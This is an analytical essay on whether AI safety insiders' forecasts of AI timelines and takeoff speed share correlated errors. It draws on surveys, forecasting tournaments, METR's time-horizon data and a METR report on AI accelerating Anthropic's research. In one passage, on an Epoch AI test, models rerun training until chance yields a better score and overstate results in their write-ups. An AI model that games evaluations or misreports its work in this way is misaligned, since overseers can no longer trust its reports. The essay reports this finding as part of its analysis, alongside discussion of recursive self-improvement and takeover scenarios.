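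So in late 2025 even a prominent member of the community thought this transition was more likely than not to take over a year. Lifland and colleagues have since become more confident of rapid change. In November 2026 they also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would be within months of AI becoming able to replace the best AI researchers. But the forecasts of six colleagues at one organisation don't show how many other members of the community expect a fast takeoff. The surveys provide reasonable evidence that many insiders share an early timeline, but much weaker evidence that they share a belief about takeoff.

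### Hedging or betting

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that people should consider a broad range of dates for transformative AI, rather than having a short or long timeline. He reasons that well-informed people from many fields disagree about when AI will transform the world, so anyone with a narrow range must assume that most of the others have worse judgment. Many forecasters also have broad distributions, but readers can't see this when others quote only a median. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years.

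Differences of this size can decide whether someone acts. Ord gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, while Kokotajlo's median implied an even chance within about four. The act considered earlier is worth doing only if the probability of an imminent takeoff exceeds one third. If a fast takeoff were certain to follow transformative AI, someone with Ord's distribution should still refrain, while someone with Kokotajlo's should go ahead.

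Ord thinks governments and academics should do more to prepare for early arrival, because the world is least ready for it. He is less sure about the people who already work on AI risk, who hedge strongly against early arrival and who he worries may be "actively betting on it coming early". A hedge gives up a little if AI comes late in order to be ready if it comes early, but a bet on early arrival goes badly if AI comes late. The community might then lack the research fields, organisations and experienced people that take a decade to build, and the public might have stopped listening after earlier warnings seemed wrong. Ord gives the example of a book that needs five years to have an effect. On his probability distribution for AI's arrival, the risk that the book comes too late removes only about a fifth of its expected value.

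He admits that it is hard to know, and that is part of the problem, because nobody can see everything the community is doing. One person who drops a five-year project to prepare for early AI is hedging if others continue theirs. But if a hundred people do so for the same reason, the community has bet on early AI without any of them intending it.

The argument has limits. Ord accepts that safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, which is a reason to favour immediate projects whatever the timeline. Forecasters who think most experts have barely considered the question will see less reason to broaden their distributions. A broad range of arrival dates is also compatible with any view of takeoff speed.

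### Spread and error correlation

The Summit attendees' dates are close together, but this doesn't show that their errors are highly correlated, because the spread of a group's answers reflects only the part of their errors that they don't share. If the dates are roughly normally distributed, a middle half five years wide implies a standard deviation of about 3.7 years. That figure would be the same whether the group was right on average or a decade too early.

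To calculate ρ, we would also need the typical size of the shared error, and the survey fits 2 years as well as it fits 10. If the shared error is typically 2 years, ρ is 2²/(2² + 3.7²), or about 0.23. If it is 10 years, ρ is about 0.88.

Forecasters can disagree widely and still share errors. In both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, AI researchers' forecasts differed from each other by decades, but their combined forecast for when machines could do every task moved from 2060 to 2047. With samples that large, independent errors mostly average out, so the shift must largely reflect something the researchers had in common, such as the news about ChatGPT.

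People's uncertainty about their own forecasts can be used to estimate ρ, but the estimate isn't very useful. Suppose each attendee expects to be wrong by about 10 years, but their dates differ by only 3.7 years. Most of their error must then be shared, with ρ at about 0.86. But much of that shared error would come from events nobody can foresee, such as a war over Taiwan that cuts off the supply of chips, and consulting outsiders wouldn't reduce it. Outsiders could correct the error that insiders share with each other but not with everyone else, but a survey of opinions can't separate that error from the rest.

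Seeing who changes their mind at the same time is more informative. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, and that Lifland's moved by a similar amount. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people revising their timelines in November 2026 in response to METR's report on Anthropic, though it also covers many sceptics. Paul Christiano, who had earlier argued for a slow takeoff, is among those who now expect very rapid progress. By Barnett's test, his agreement counts for more than a long-standing believer's.

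METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, but would not have been surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times. Everyone who relied on the estimate has probably changed their views too much if the true speedup is near 1.3, and too little if it is near 3.

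## Evidence on where the community's beliefs come from

People can come to share an error by copying each other's conclusions or by relying on the same arguments and data. A community can also attract people who already lean the same way. All three probably happen in AI safety, as they do in most fields, but the evidence is uneven and mostly concerns timelines.

### Deference

Sam Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, suspected that few people who quote a timeline had worked it out themselves. If they treat each other's dates as independent, they count the same evidence repeatedly, when all of it may come from "the same (e.g.) ten people". Clarke feared that members would become too sure of their dates and think the community had largely settled the question.

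How much this matters depends on how followers divide among the people they copy. Suppose everyone copies one of ten equally accurate thinkers whose errors are independent, and let w be the share of the group that follows each thinker. The group's average is then as accurate as the average of 1/Σw² independent thinkers. With equal shares, that is ten, however large the group is. If half the group follows one thinker and the rest divide evenly among the other nine, it is only 3.6.

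A commenter on Clarke's post had once traced such a chain. In about 2018, over a dozen people told the commenter that AI would soon reach a certain milestone, and their only reason was that smart people they trusted had said so. The commenter asked further and heard that the claim came from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The dozen opinions therefore amounted to about one independent opinion, though it was a well-founded one, since AI did reach the milestone around a year later.

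Clarke's post had no data, but it invited readers to take a survey. That October, 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum took it, naming the people they deferred to most, second most and third most on timelines. The two most common answers were the respondent's own "inside view" and Ajeya Cotra, and each came up at least twice as often as any other. Cotra's 2020 report, known as "bio anchors", estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI to match the human brain. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, well ahead of everyone else.

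The organisers thought some of these people's views depended on similar assumptions, so they also counted them in clusters. They put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano in one cluster, and Yudkowsky in another with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he founded. Kokotajlo had a cluster to himself. This grouping reduces the five people named most often to three sources of opinion.

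One forum user admitted to being heavily influenced by both Cotra's date of 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's forecast of five to seven years, though the two disagreed by more than a decade. This user also suspected themselves of having claimed an inside view in the survey when they really had confusion, intuition and beliefs picked up from the people around them. Another reader thought people might avoid admitting, even anonymously, that they had no view of their own, so the survey might show only whom people claim to defer to.

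The survey is direct evidence that a few people had a lot of influence in 2022, but it didn't measure how heavily respondents relied on anyone. We therefore can't tell whether copying was above the level at which a majority stops correcting a mistaken leader. The respondents also selected themselves, and they answered just before the release of ChatGPT. Nobody seems to have repeated the survey since, or to have asked whom people trust on takeoff speed.

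It is also unclear whether deference made people's timelines shorter or longer. Kokotajlo has argued that information cascades made timelines too long, because the readers he polled had notably shorter timelines in their inside views than after taking other people's opinions into account. Cotra's report may have had the same effect. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of Clarke's post, a critic argued that the report's method would have greatly overestimated the computing power needed for AI to match human vision or language. Someone who defended the report as the best public model agreed that its estimates were far too high. People who deferred to the report in 2022 therefore probably shared an error that made AI seem further away.

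Members can also share a habit of dismissing the same people. Another commenter on Clarke's post called this "anti-deference" and gave the example of the AI critic Gary Marcus, whose doubts might make some members more confident that AGI is near. The commenter thought the community also neglected whole fields, such as cognitive science and the history of technology.

### Shared arguments

The best-known arguments for a fast takeoff all use the same feedback loop. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked what happens when an AI can use its gains in intelligence to make itself more intelligent still. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) described the rate at which intelligence grows as the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of doing so. Once the AI supplies most of the effort, effort rises with intelligence. Growth is then exponential if the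 difficulty stays constant, and faster if the difficulty falls.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) applied the loop to language models and argued that automated researchers could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. *AI 2027* (2025) presented the loop as a story in which AI takes over first the coding at a leading company and then the research. The AI Futures Model expressed the loop in equations.

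These works have reached the community. Transformer reports that many of today's most prominent researchers say Yudkowsky's writings were formative in their decision to join the field. The works also share a weak point, which is that the loop they describe slows down if research ideas get harder to find too quickly.

But they don't all use the same evidence. The AI Futures Project compares its model with one by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, which relies mainly on how quickly AI software has become more efficient. Its own model focuses on "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and learning from experiments. The two models could therefore make somewhat different mistakes about the same loop. However, the AI Futures Project says that only some of its model's inputs come from data and the rest are "intuitive guesses", so people who adopt its results are also relying on those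 guesses.

### Shared data

Timeline models have a clearer common origin. Cotra's report, Davidson's earlier takeoff model and GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI, all estimated the computing power needed for AGI by comparison with the human brain. The AI Futures Project replaced that comparison with METR's measurements of task length, which removed one source of shared error but introduced another.

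METR measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" has doubled about every six or seven months over the long run. Ududec (2025) writes in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* that these measurements underlie many timeline forecasts and have become "load-bearing" for predictions about AI's economic effects and risks.

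*How to game the METR plot* (2025) argues that the AI safety community in particular relies far too heavily on METR's time-horizon estimates. The best models' time horizons rose from one hour to about four during 2025, and METR had only 14 tasks in that range. Within six hours of METR publishing its result for Claude Opus 4.5, two popular safety researchers announced that their views had changed greatly. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.

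One of the main researchers behind the measurements largely agrees about the misuse. In a note published by METR (2026), the researcher says that many people overstate the precision of the results, and identifies two errors that everyone who uses them could share. First, most of the longer tasks have only estimated human completion times, so a consistent mistake in the estimates would distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. Second, forecasters have to guess how much easier each further doubling will be than the last. They have little data for this guess, yet changing it can move the arrival of fully automated coding in the AI Futures Model from 2028 to 2050.

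The long-run trend is more reliable than any single result. In the discussion below *How to game the METR plot*, a METR employee fitted a different curve to the data, and a reader re-estimated the horizons without assuming any particular curve. Both still found roughly exponential growth. The trend is harder to interpret outside the test. Epoch AI asked in 2025 why people were still writing their own emails if AI could do most hour-long tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* suggests that the graph convinced even experts partly because it gave rigour to a story that many people already accepted.

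Critics can exaggerate the community's dependence on METR. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* (2025) accused believers in short timelines, especially *AI 2027*, of relying on this one METR graph. Contributors to *AI 2027* replied that they had nearly finished the scenario before METR published, and one added that the graph had shifted their own timelines slightly later. The critic later added a note conceding the main point: "It looks like I was wrong!" But the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, has relied on METR more since then, and the timelines part of its December 2025 model extrapolates METR's measurements.

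This is the best-documented way in which members could share an error, because anyone can check what goes into a published model. It applies mainly to timelines. A mistake in METR's trend would shift many people's dates together, but would have little bearing on how fast AI would improve once it could do all the research itself.

### Which people stay and which arguments spread

Critics of the Summit survey pointed out that people who expect AI to develop slowly have less reason to join a community that prepares for a sudden change. The economist Philip Trammell, quoted in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, describes a subtler form of selection in which people hear the case for an unusual belief in stages, and those who find a stage unconvincing leave.

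Suppose the case has five steps, 70% of the people who hear each step accept it, and the rest stop listening. Of 1,000 people who start, 240 hear all five steps and 168 accept the whole case. A survey of those who know the full argument would find 70% support, although only 17% of the original group would be persuaded if they all heard it. Believers would also find that most people who had considered a given sceptic's objection had rejected it. Both results would occur whether or not the belief is true.

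*My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (Nuño Sempere, 2023) applies a similar idea to the arguments themselves. A small, intelligent community has spent years developing arguments about the dangers of AGI, but no community has put the same effort into finding arguments against them. Sempere quotes a colleague at the forecasting group Samotsvety who compares this with Christian apologetics, where many more people defend Christianity full-time than criticise it full-time. People who think the case for AI risk is nonsense usually work on something else, so the strongest sceptical case may never get written.

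The colleague also points out that defenders of evolution have had a similar advantage over creationists, so the imbalance doesn't show that a belief is false. But it does make "we have answered all the objections" a weaker argument than it sounds. One person replied to Sempere that people have argued about AI risk for decades, so anyone can find the main objections with a little searching, but granted that critics had made a shallower effort. Contrary to what Trammell's argument predicts, one commenter on it had become more worried after four years of reading critics such as the economist Robin Hanson, because the critics often seemed not to address the main points.

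Selection of this kind is plausible, but nobody has measured it. Sempere also wrote about high estimates of existential risk rather than takeoff speed, and concedes that the essay is largely a reaction to a worldview from 2016 to 2019 that perhaps nobody still holds. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a large training programme for safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. Programmes like this could test for selection directly and fairly cheaply by asking all applicants about takeoff before they start and again a year later, including those who drop out.

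### Money and social pressure

Transformer documents close financial ties within the AI safety community. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024 and is also Transformer's main funder. A small group of donors linked to effective altruism pays for much of the training of new researchers. METR has hired from some of the same funding and recruiting organisations, and began as a project of a research centre that Christiano founded. So some of the people who produce the evidence, fund the research and interpret the results know each other well.

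Such ties could spread a belief, but they don't show that anyone changed their mind to get a grant. There is a little more evidence that funders' beliefs affect what they support. An advocate of research into enhancing human intelligence reported that more than five funders in these circles had all dismissed the idea because they thought timelines were short.

The evidence of social pressure is mostly personal testimony. Sempere noticed that people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area often became more worried about AI, and suspected that leaders there treated arguments for short timelines as the rational ones. He also quotes a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on clear thinking, who said that part of the hidden aim was to make participants afraid of AI risk "in a very particular way". Sempere limits these claims to that organisation and the camp it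 ran for young people until 2019. People who move to the Bay Area may also become more worried because they meet researchers who know more.

Belief in short timelines can itself increase isolation. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center told Transformer that someone who expects AGI within two years may feel there is no time to write papers. Researchers who skip journals and conferences get quicker feedback from colleagues who share their assumptions, but less from reviewers with other views.

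### Disagreement inside the community

Members have long argued about takeoff in public, which is the strongest evidence against simple groupthink. Yudkowsky debated it with Hanson in 2008, before LessWrong existed. Ten years later, Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* argued that slightly weaker AI would already be transforming the economy by the time the most powerful systems arrived. Yudkowsky expected a much more abrupt jump, and the two debated the question at length in 2021. Cotra and Kokotajlo had very different timelines when both were among the people members deferred to most.

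*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which reports interviews with 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, also found more division than an outsider might expect. Four thought a "hard takeoff", lasting from hours to months, was likely, and one thought it unlikely, though not every interview covered the question. Some interviewees named insularity and a lack of independent thought among the community's mistakes. Daniel Filan said many people had once expected the first general AI to resemble AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, because it was the exciting breakthrough of the time, and he wondered whether they were now making the same mistake about language models. However, the sample included nobody from MIRI, and everyone in it already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously.

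These disputes also cover a narrower range than they seem to. Even in Christiano's "slow" takeoff, world output doubles within four years, whereas it now takes over twenty. An economist who expects AI to raise growth by a percentage point or two disagrees with both Yudkowsky and Christiano. Community members who have heard the two argue have heard good objections to each one's view, but not necessarily to the assumption they share, that AI will transform the world within a few years of matching people.

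The community also has habits that limit double counting. Clarke asked people to say whom they were deferring to, and many members distinguish their independent impression from the view they hold after considering what others think. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project published his model's median date, late 2030, next to his own, mid-2032. He set his own date later mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. Another forecaster wrote in 2026 that they quoted probabilities close to their independent view to avoid starting a cascade of deference, but found it hard to separate that view from their conversations with many other people.

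These habits make copied conclusions easier to spot than shared arguments. In a reply to a commenter, Clarke explained that being persuaded by someone's argument doesn't count as deference. Two people who accept the feedback loop after reading *Superintelligence* can therefore each honestly report an independent impression, and if the argument has a flaw, they will both be wrong.

The community's common argument about takeoff is documented, but the influence of deference, selection and social pressure on its takeoff beliefs is inferred from evidence about timelines and existential risk. If the argument is flawed, some shared error about takeoff is likely, but this evidence cannot show whether the argument is flawed.

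## The record of forecasts by insiders and outsiders

Nobody can yet check forecasts of takeoff speed, but the target dates of many older forecasts of AI progress have passed, and most predicted slower progress than occurred. Both insiders and outsiders made this mistake, but superforecasters, who look like ideal outsiders, were further off than people who knew the field.

### The 2022 tournament

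The clearest evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war forecast the answers to 172 questions and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to four AI results that then happened:

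| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's actual score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's actual score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's actual score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Independent errors mostly cancel out in a group's combined forecast, so much of the superforecasters' error must have been shared. This is the strongest evidence that outsiders can share an error of their own, in this case underestimating the pace of progress.

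It is less clear how much trust should shift from the superforecasters to the experts. The experts gave the olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, and the ratios for the other three results were between 2.2 and 3.5. All four results depended largely on how quickly language models would improve, so they are closer to one test than to four. For someone who had trusted the two groups equally, a single test with a ratio of 3 would raise the experts' share of trust from 50% to 75%. Four independent tests with the actual ratios, which multiply to about 65, would raise it to over 98%.

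Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected far too much carbon capture, the experts by more. The experts therefore expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but were closer to the truth only about AI. Some of their success on AI may come from a general tendency to expect rapid change rather than from a better understanding of the field.

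Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple rule that extends the current trend. This is partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly, but the result suggests choosing outsiders by their methods as well as their reputations.

### Later forecasts

More recent forecasts show a similar pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by several groups with the following 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, slightly. Todd, an insider who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, also underestimated it. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by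 the end of 2026. Most forecasters on the same panel expected less. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Almost everyone underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In December 2024, over a thousand published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions each with a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054, but AI solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Consulting outsiders would not have helped here, because they made the same mistake as the insiders.

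However, most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there have been none. People who underestimate what AI can do may still be good judges of how quickly it changes the world outside the laboratory.

### The biological anchors report

The community's most influential forecast of the early 2020s was also too slow. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors estimated the computing power needed for transformative AI from several biological quantities. These ranged from the computation a human brain does between birth and adulthood to all the computation in the evolution of animal brains. Cotra then estimated when a company could afford that much computing power. Her median date was about 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040.

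In 2021, Yudkowsky attacked the method, arguing that AI systems use computing power so differently from brains or evolution that comparing them is almost useless for predicting when AI will arrive. Holden Karnofsky replied that he valued the report mainly as a rough upper limit on how long AI would take, which is a more modest claim than a median estimate.

One input to Cotra's report was probably much too pessimistic. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing power needed for a given result every two to three years. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the halving time for language models had been about eight months. Over five years, the computing power needed falls by a factor of 4 if it halves every two and a half years, and by a factor of about 180 if it halves every eight months.

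Expecting AI too late encourages restraint in someone considering a drastic step to prevent an imminent takeoff, though it may also lead a community to neglect urgent work. A critic in 2020 who assumed that the community was exaggerating how soon AI would arrive would have been wrong, because the community expected it too late.

### From *AI 2027* to November 2026

The best-known insider forecast since then erred the other way. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a takeoff that begins with fully automated coding and reaches superintelligence before the end of 2027. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. These views are consistent because the chance that AGI takes much longer is spread over many later years.

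The forecasts of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, have since moved in both directions:

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI is most likely in 2027, though Lifland's median is 2031 |
| July 2025 | Lifland's median for AGI is 2033 |
| Winter 2025–26 | Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding is mid-2028 |
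| August 2026 | Kokotajlo sees an even chance that AI can replace the best human AI researchers before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All six forecasters think AI will probably be able to replace those researchers in 2027 |

The dates in the table don't form a single series because they refer to different milestones and come from different forecasters. The difference in forecasters confused the press. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the project's website used to show milestones based on Lifland's settings by default but has since switched to Kokotajlo's.

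That winter's later dates came from a new model in which AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding. Events also seemed to support later dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the quantities they could measure had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they raised to about 75% when more data came in. At 65%, the takeoff they had described would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They were grading their own forecast, but Todd also counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate, so it was closer to the truth than most cautious forecasts, even though many people had considered it wild.

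In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported only slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them. The three had come to prefer extrapolating how much AI speeds up software engineers over extrapolating METR's time horizons.

Less than three months later, METR reported on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR was right, overall progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They looked for the fault in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

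They then used several methods to forecast when AI will be able to replace the best researchers. A straight-line projection of recent progress gave the second half of 2027, and a projection of the speedup people report from using AI gave mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, came from keeping only the runs of the old model that matched METR's estimate. When they also required the runs to match a smaller speedup in May, the date moved later. These results depend heavily on METR's estimate and on figures from Anthropic, so they are not separate confirmations, and a mistake in those inputs could move most of them together.

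The changes of direction count against the idea that the group simply wants AI to arrive soon, since such a group would have had little reason to lengthen its timelines in 2025. They also show that the forecasts are unstable. Someone who planned a drastic, irreversible step around the group's date would have had one deadline in January, another in August and a third in November.

### One report and many changes of mind

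METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has probably influenced the community's recent beliefs about takeoff more than any other document. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining the performance of released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team found that the pace of progress had doubled on well-defined tasks. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

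*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why a doubling in the overall pace of AI progress can imply a larger speedup in algorithmic progress. AI capabilities depend on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so if better algorithms alone doubled the overall pace, they would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speedup.

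Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labour, so a speedup of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that AI must now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve times. The agreement is some reassurance, although both figures concern the same company.

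Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra notes that the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speedup. So nearly everyone who changed their mind because of the report was trusting METR's judgment. The unredacted evidence is also consistent with a much smaller effect. Lorica reports that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the comparison includes other companies' models. If 1.4 is right and AI accounts for the same share, AI's own contribution is a speedup of about 1.3, which would have surprised the AI Futures Project much less than 1.7.

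METR published on 5 November, Cotra's article appeared the next day, and the AI Futures Project published its new dates on 10 November. On 13 November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

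Others have changed their forecasts too. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Sentinel's co-founder Nuño Sempere published a sceptical essay on AI risk in 2023. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, describes Christiano's view that, if nobody slows down, there is a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year.

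These people also talk to each other. Cotra works at METR, but she had no part in this project and did not see the unredacted report. Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on her article before she published it. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, worked with Patel on significant parts of the research and writing for Patel's essay. Christiano explained his position on Patel's podcast.

Patel's change of mind is still partly independent evidence. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel recalls spending the previous year and a half arguing that AI models lack basic abilities to learn, so by Barnett's test his agreement counts for more than a long-time believer's. He also says that his views changed over three months, mostly before METR's report, and that progress in mathematics was an important reason.

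Patel argues that AI is best at problems with answers it can check, and that much of AI research consists of such problems. A company can test whether a new training recipe works without needing an elegant theory to explain the result. Toby Ord has objected that AI shows little sign of asking powerful new questions in mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research may need it even less. This argument doesn't depend on METR's work, though Patel also cites it, along with Anthropic's figures on its own automation and OpenAI's on how heavily its researchers use AI.

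To find out how much these changes of mind depend on one another, someone could ask each forecaster what date they would give if METR had found a speedup of only 1.3. Anyone who would go back to their October date has added almost nothing to METR's evidence, while anyone whose date would barely move has other reasons, which we can examine separately. Publishing these conditional forecasts would take little effort. It would also help to see who revises their dates if METR corrects its estimate.

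Two weeks after the Anthropic report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented tests of public models that pointed in the same direction. Those tests rely on different evidence, but METR ran both studies. An equally detailed investigation of OpenAI or Google by another organisation would be a much more independent check.

We should expect sensible people to react similarly to good evidence, but we should count METR's report only once, however many people cite it. If the report accounts for half the variance in the errors of five forecasts, the five together are less informative than two independent ones.

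### A dissenter who has seen the same evidence

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, knows the arguments for a fast takeoff well and remains unconvinced. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

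Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about whether AI could keep improving rapidly with a fixed stock of chips and data. Kokotajlo thinks that progress will probably accelerate a lot once AI has fully automated AI research. Erdil doubts that software improvements alone could produce about ten years of progress in six months. METR's report doesn't settle this, because Anthropic's computing power kept growing while METR measured the speedup. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, but it remains unclear how long progress would keep accelerating if computing power stopped growing.

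Erdil's estimate of a one in five chance of an intelligence explosion in about three years is very high by ordinary standards, and he and Kokotajlo agreed that civilisation needs a serious plan. They also agreed that their probabilities don't differ hugely, but the difference can determine whether a drastic act is justified. The act considered earlier is worth doing at Kokotajlo's probability but not at Erdil's.

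### Fast progress is not yet a fast takeoff

The forecasting record is mostly about how quickly AI improves. A fast takeoff also requires AI research to keep accelerating after AI takes it over. METR's finding concerns the first stage of that feedback loop, but other tests suggest AI is still some way from running the loop by itself.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how Epoch AI tried to test this in October. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method for improving a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with a method that people had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

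GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But its method slowed training, and the part that counted achieved only 15% given equal training time. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated the results. Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

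Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the human method during training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method from memory, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up. Neither matched the original, which suggests that they have trouble both coming up with research ideas and carrying them out. But this was only one task, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

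*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies of unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

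These results are compatible with METR's. A researcher can work much faster with an AI that writes the code and runs the experiments, even if the AI can't manage a whole project. But if people must still do a tenth of the work at their old pace, research can go at most ten times as fast, however good the AI is at the rest. For AI research to keep accelerating, the human share of the work has to keep shrinking.

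It may shrink quickly, and the models Epoch AI tested were less capable than the best ones Anthropic had internally in October. METR's report is therefore a good reason to raise the probability of a fast takeoff, but given Epoch AI's results, it would be premature to treat one as already under way.

Even an accurate probability of takeoff is not enough to tell whether a drastic act is worthwhile, because that also depends on what the act would achieve, whom it might harm and how others would respond. In the tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risks, so being right about benchmarks doesn't make someone a better judge of how dangerous AI is, let alone of what to do about it.

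### How much weight outsiders deserve now

The record is a reason to give typical outsiders less weight on questions about the pace of AI progress. In the earlier calculation, one independent outsider's weight falls from a third to a fifth if the outsider has a bias about as large as an insider's typical error. The superforecasters' record suggests a bias at least that large on some questions.

But a bias is less of a problem once we know its direction. We can move a superforecaster's date earlier instead of ignoring the forecast, although we may overcorrect if the forecaster has already learned from the mistake. By the end of 2025, for example, Todd had identified two reasons his forecasts had been too slow, and he did better afterwards. The outside panel that gave much later dates for AGI answered in April and May 2026, so some of its members may have changed their minds since.

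Insiders have no successful forecasts of takeoff itself, so the record gives much less reason to discount outsiders on that question. The most useful outsiders would be people who understand a specific part of the feedback loop, such as how heavily research depends on experiments or how quickly companies can build computing capacity. Someone like Erdil, who follows the evidence closely and disagrees about the mechanism, is more useful than a general sceptic who expected AI to stall.

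Outsiders' judgment should keep most of its weight when the question is whether to take a drastic step. A lawyer, a diplomat or a security specialist may know little about how fast AI is improving, but can judge whether the step would work and what it might provoke. To use both kinds of knowledge, one could give such people several probabilities of an imminent takeoff, including the insiders' own, and ask at which of them, if any, they would support the step. If they would oppose it even at the insiders' figure, their opposition can't be due to thinking a takeoff less likely than insiders do.

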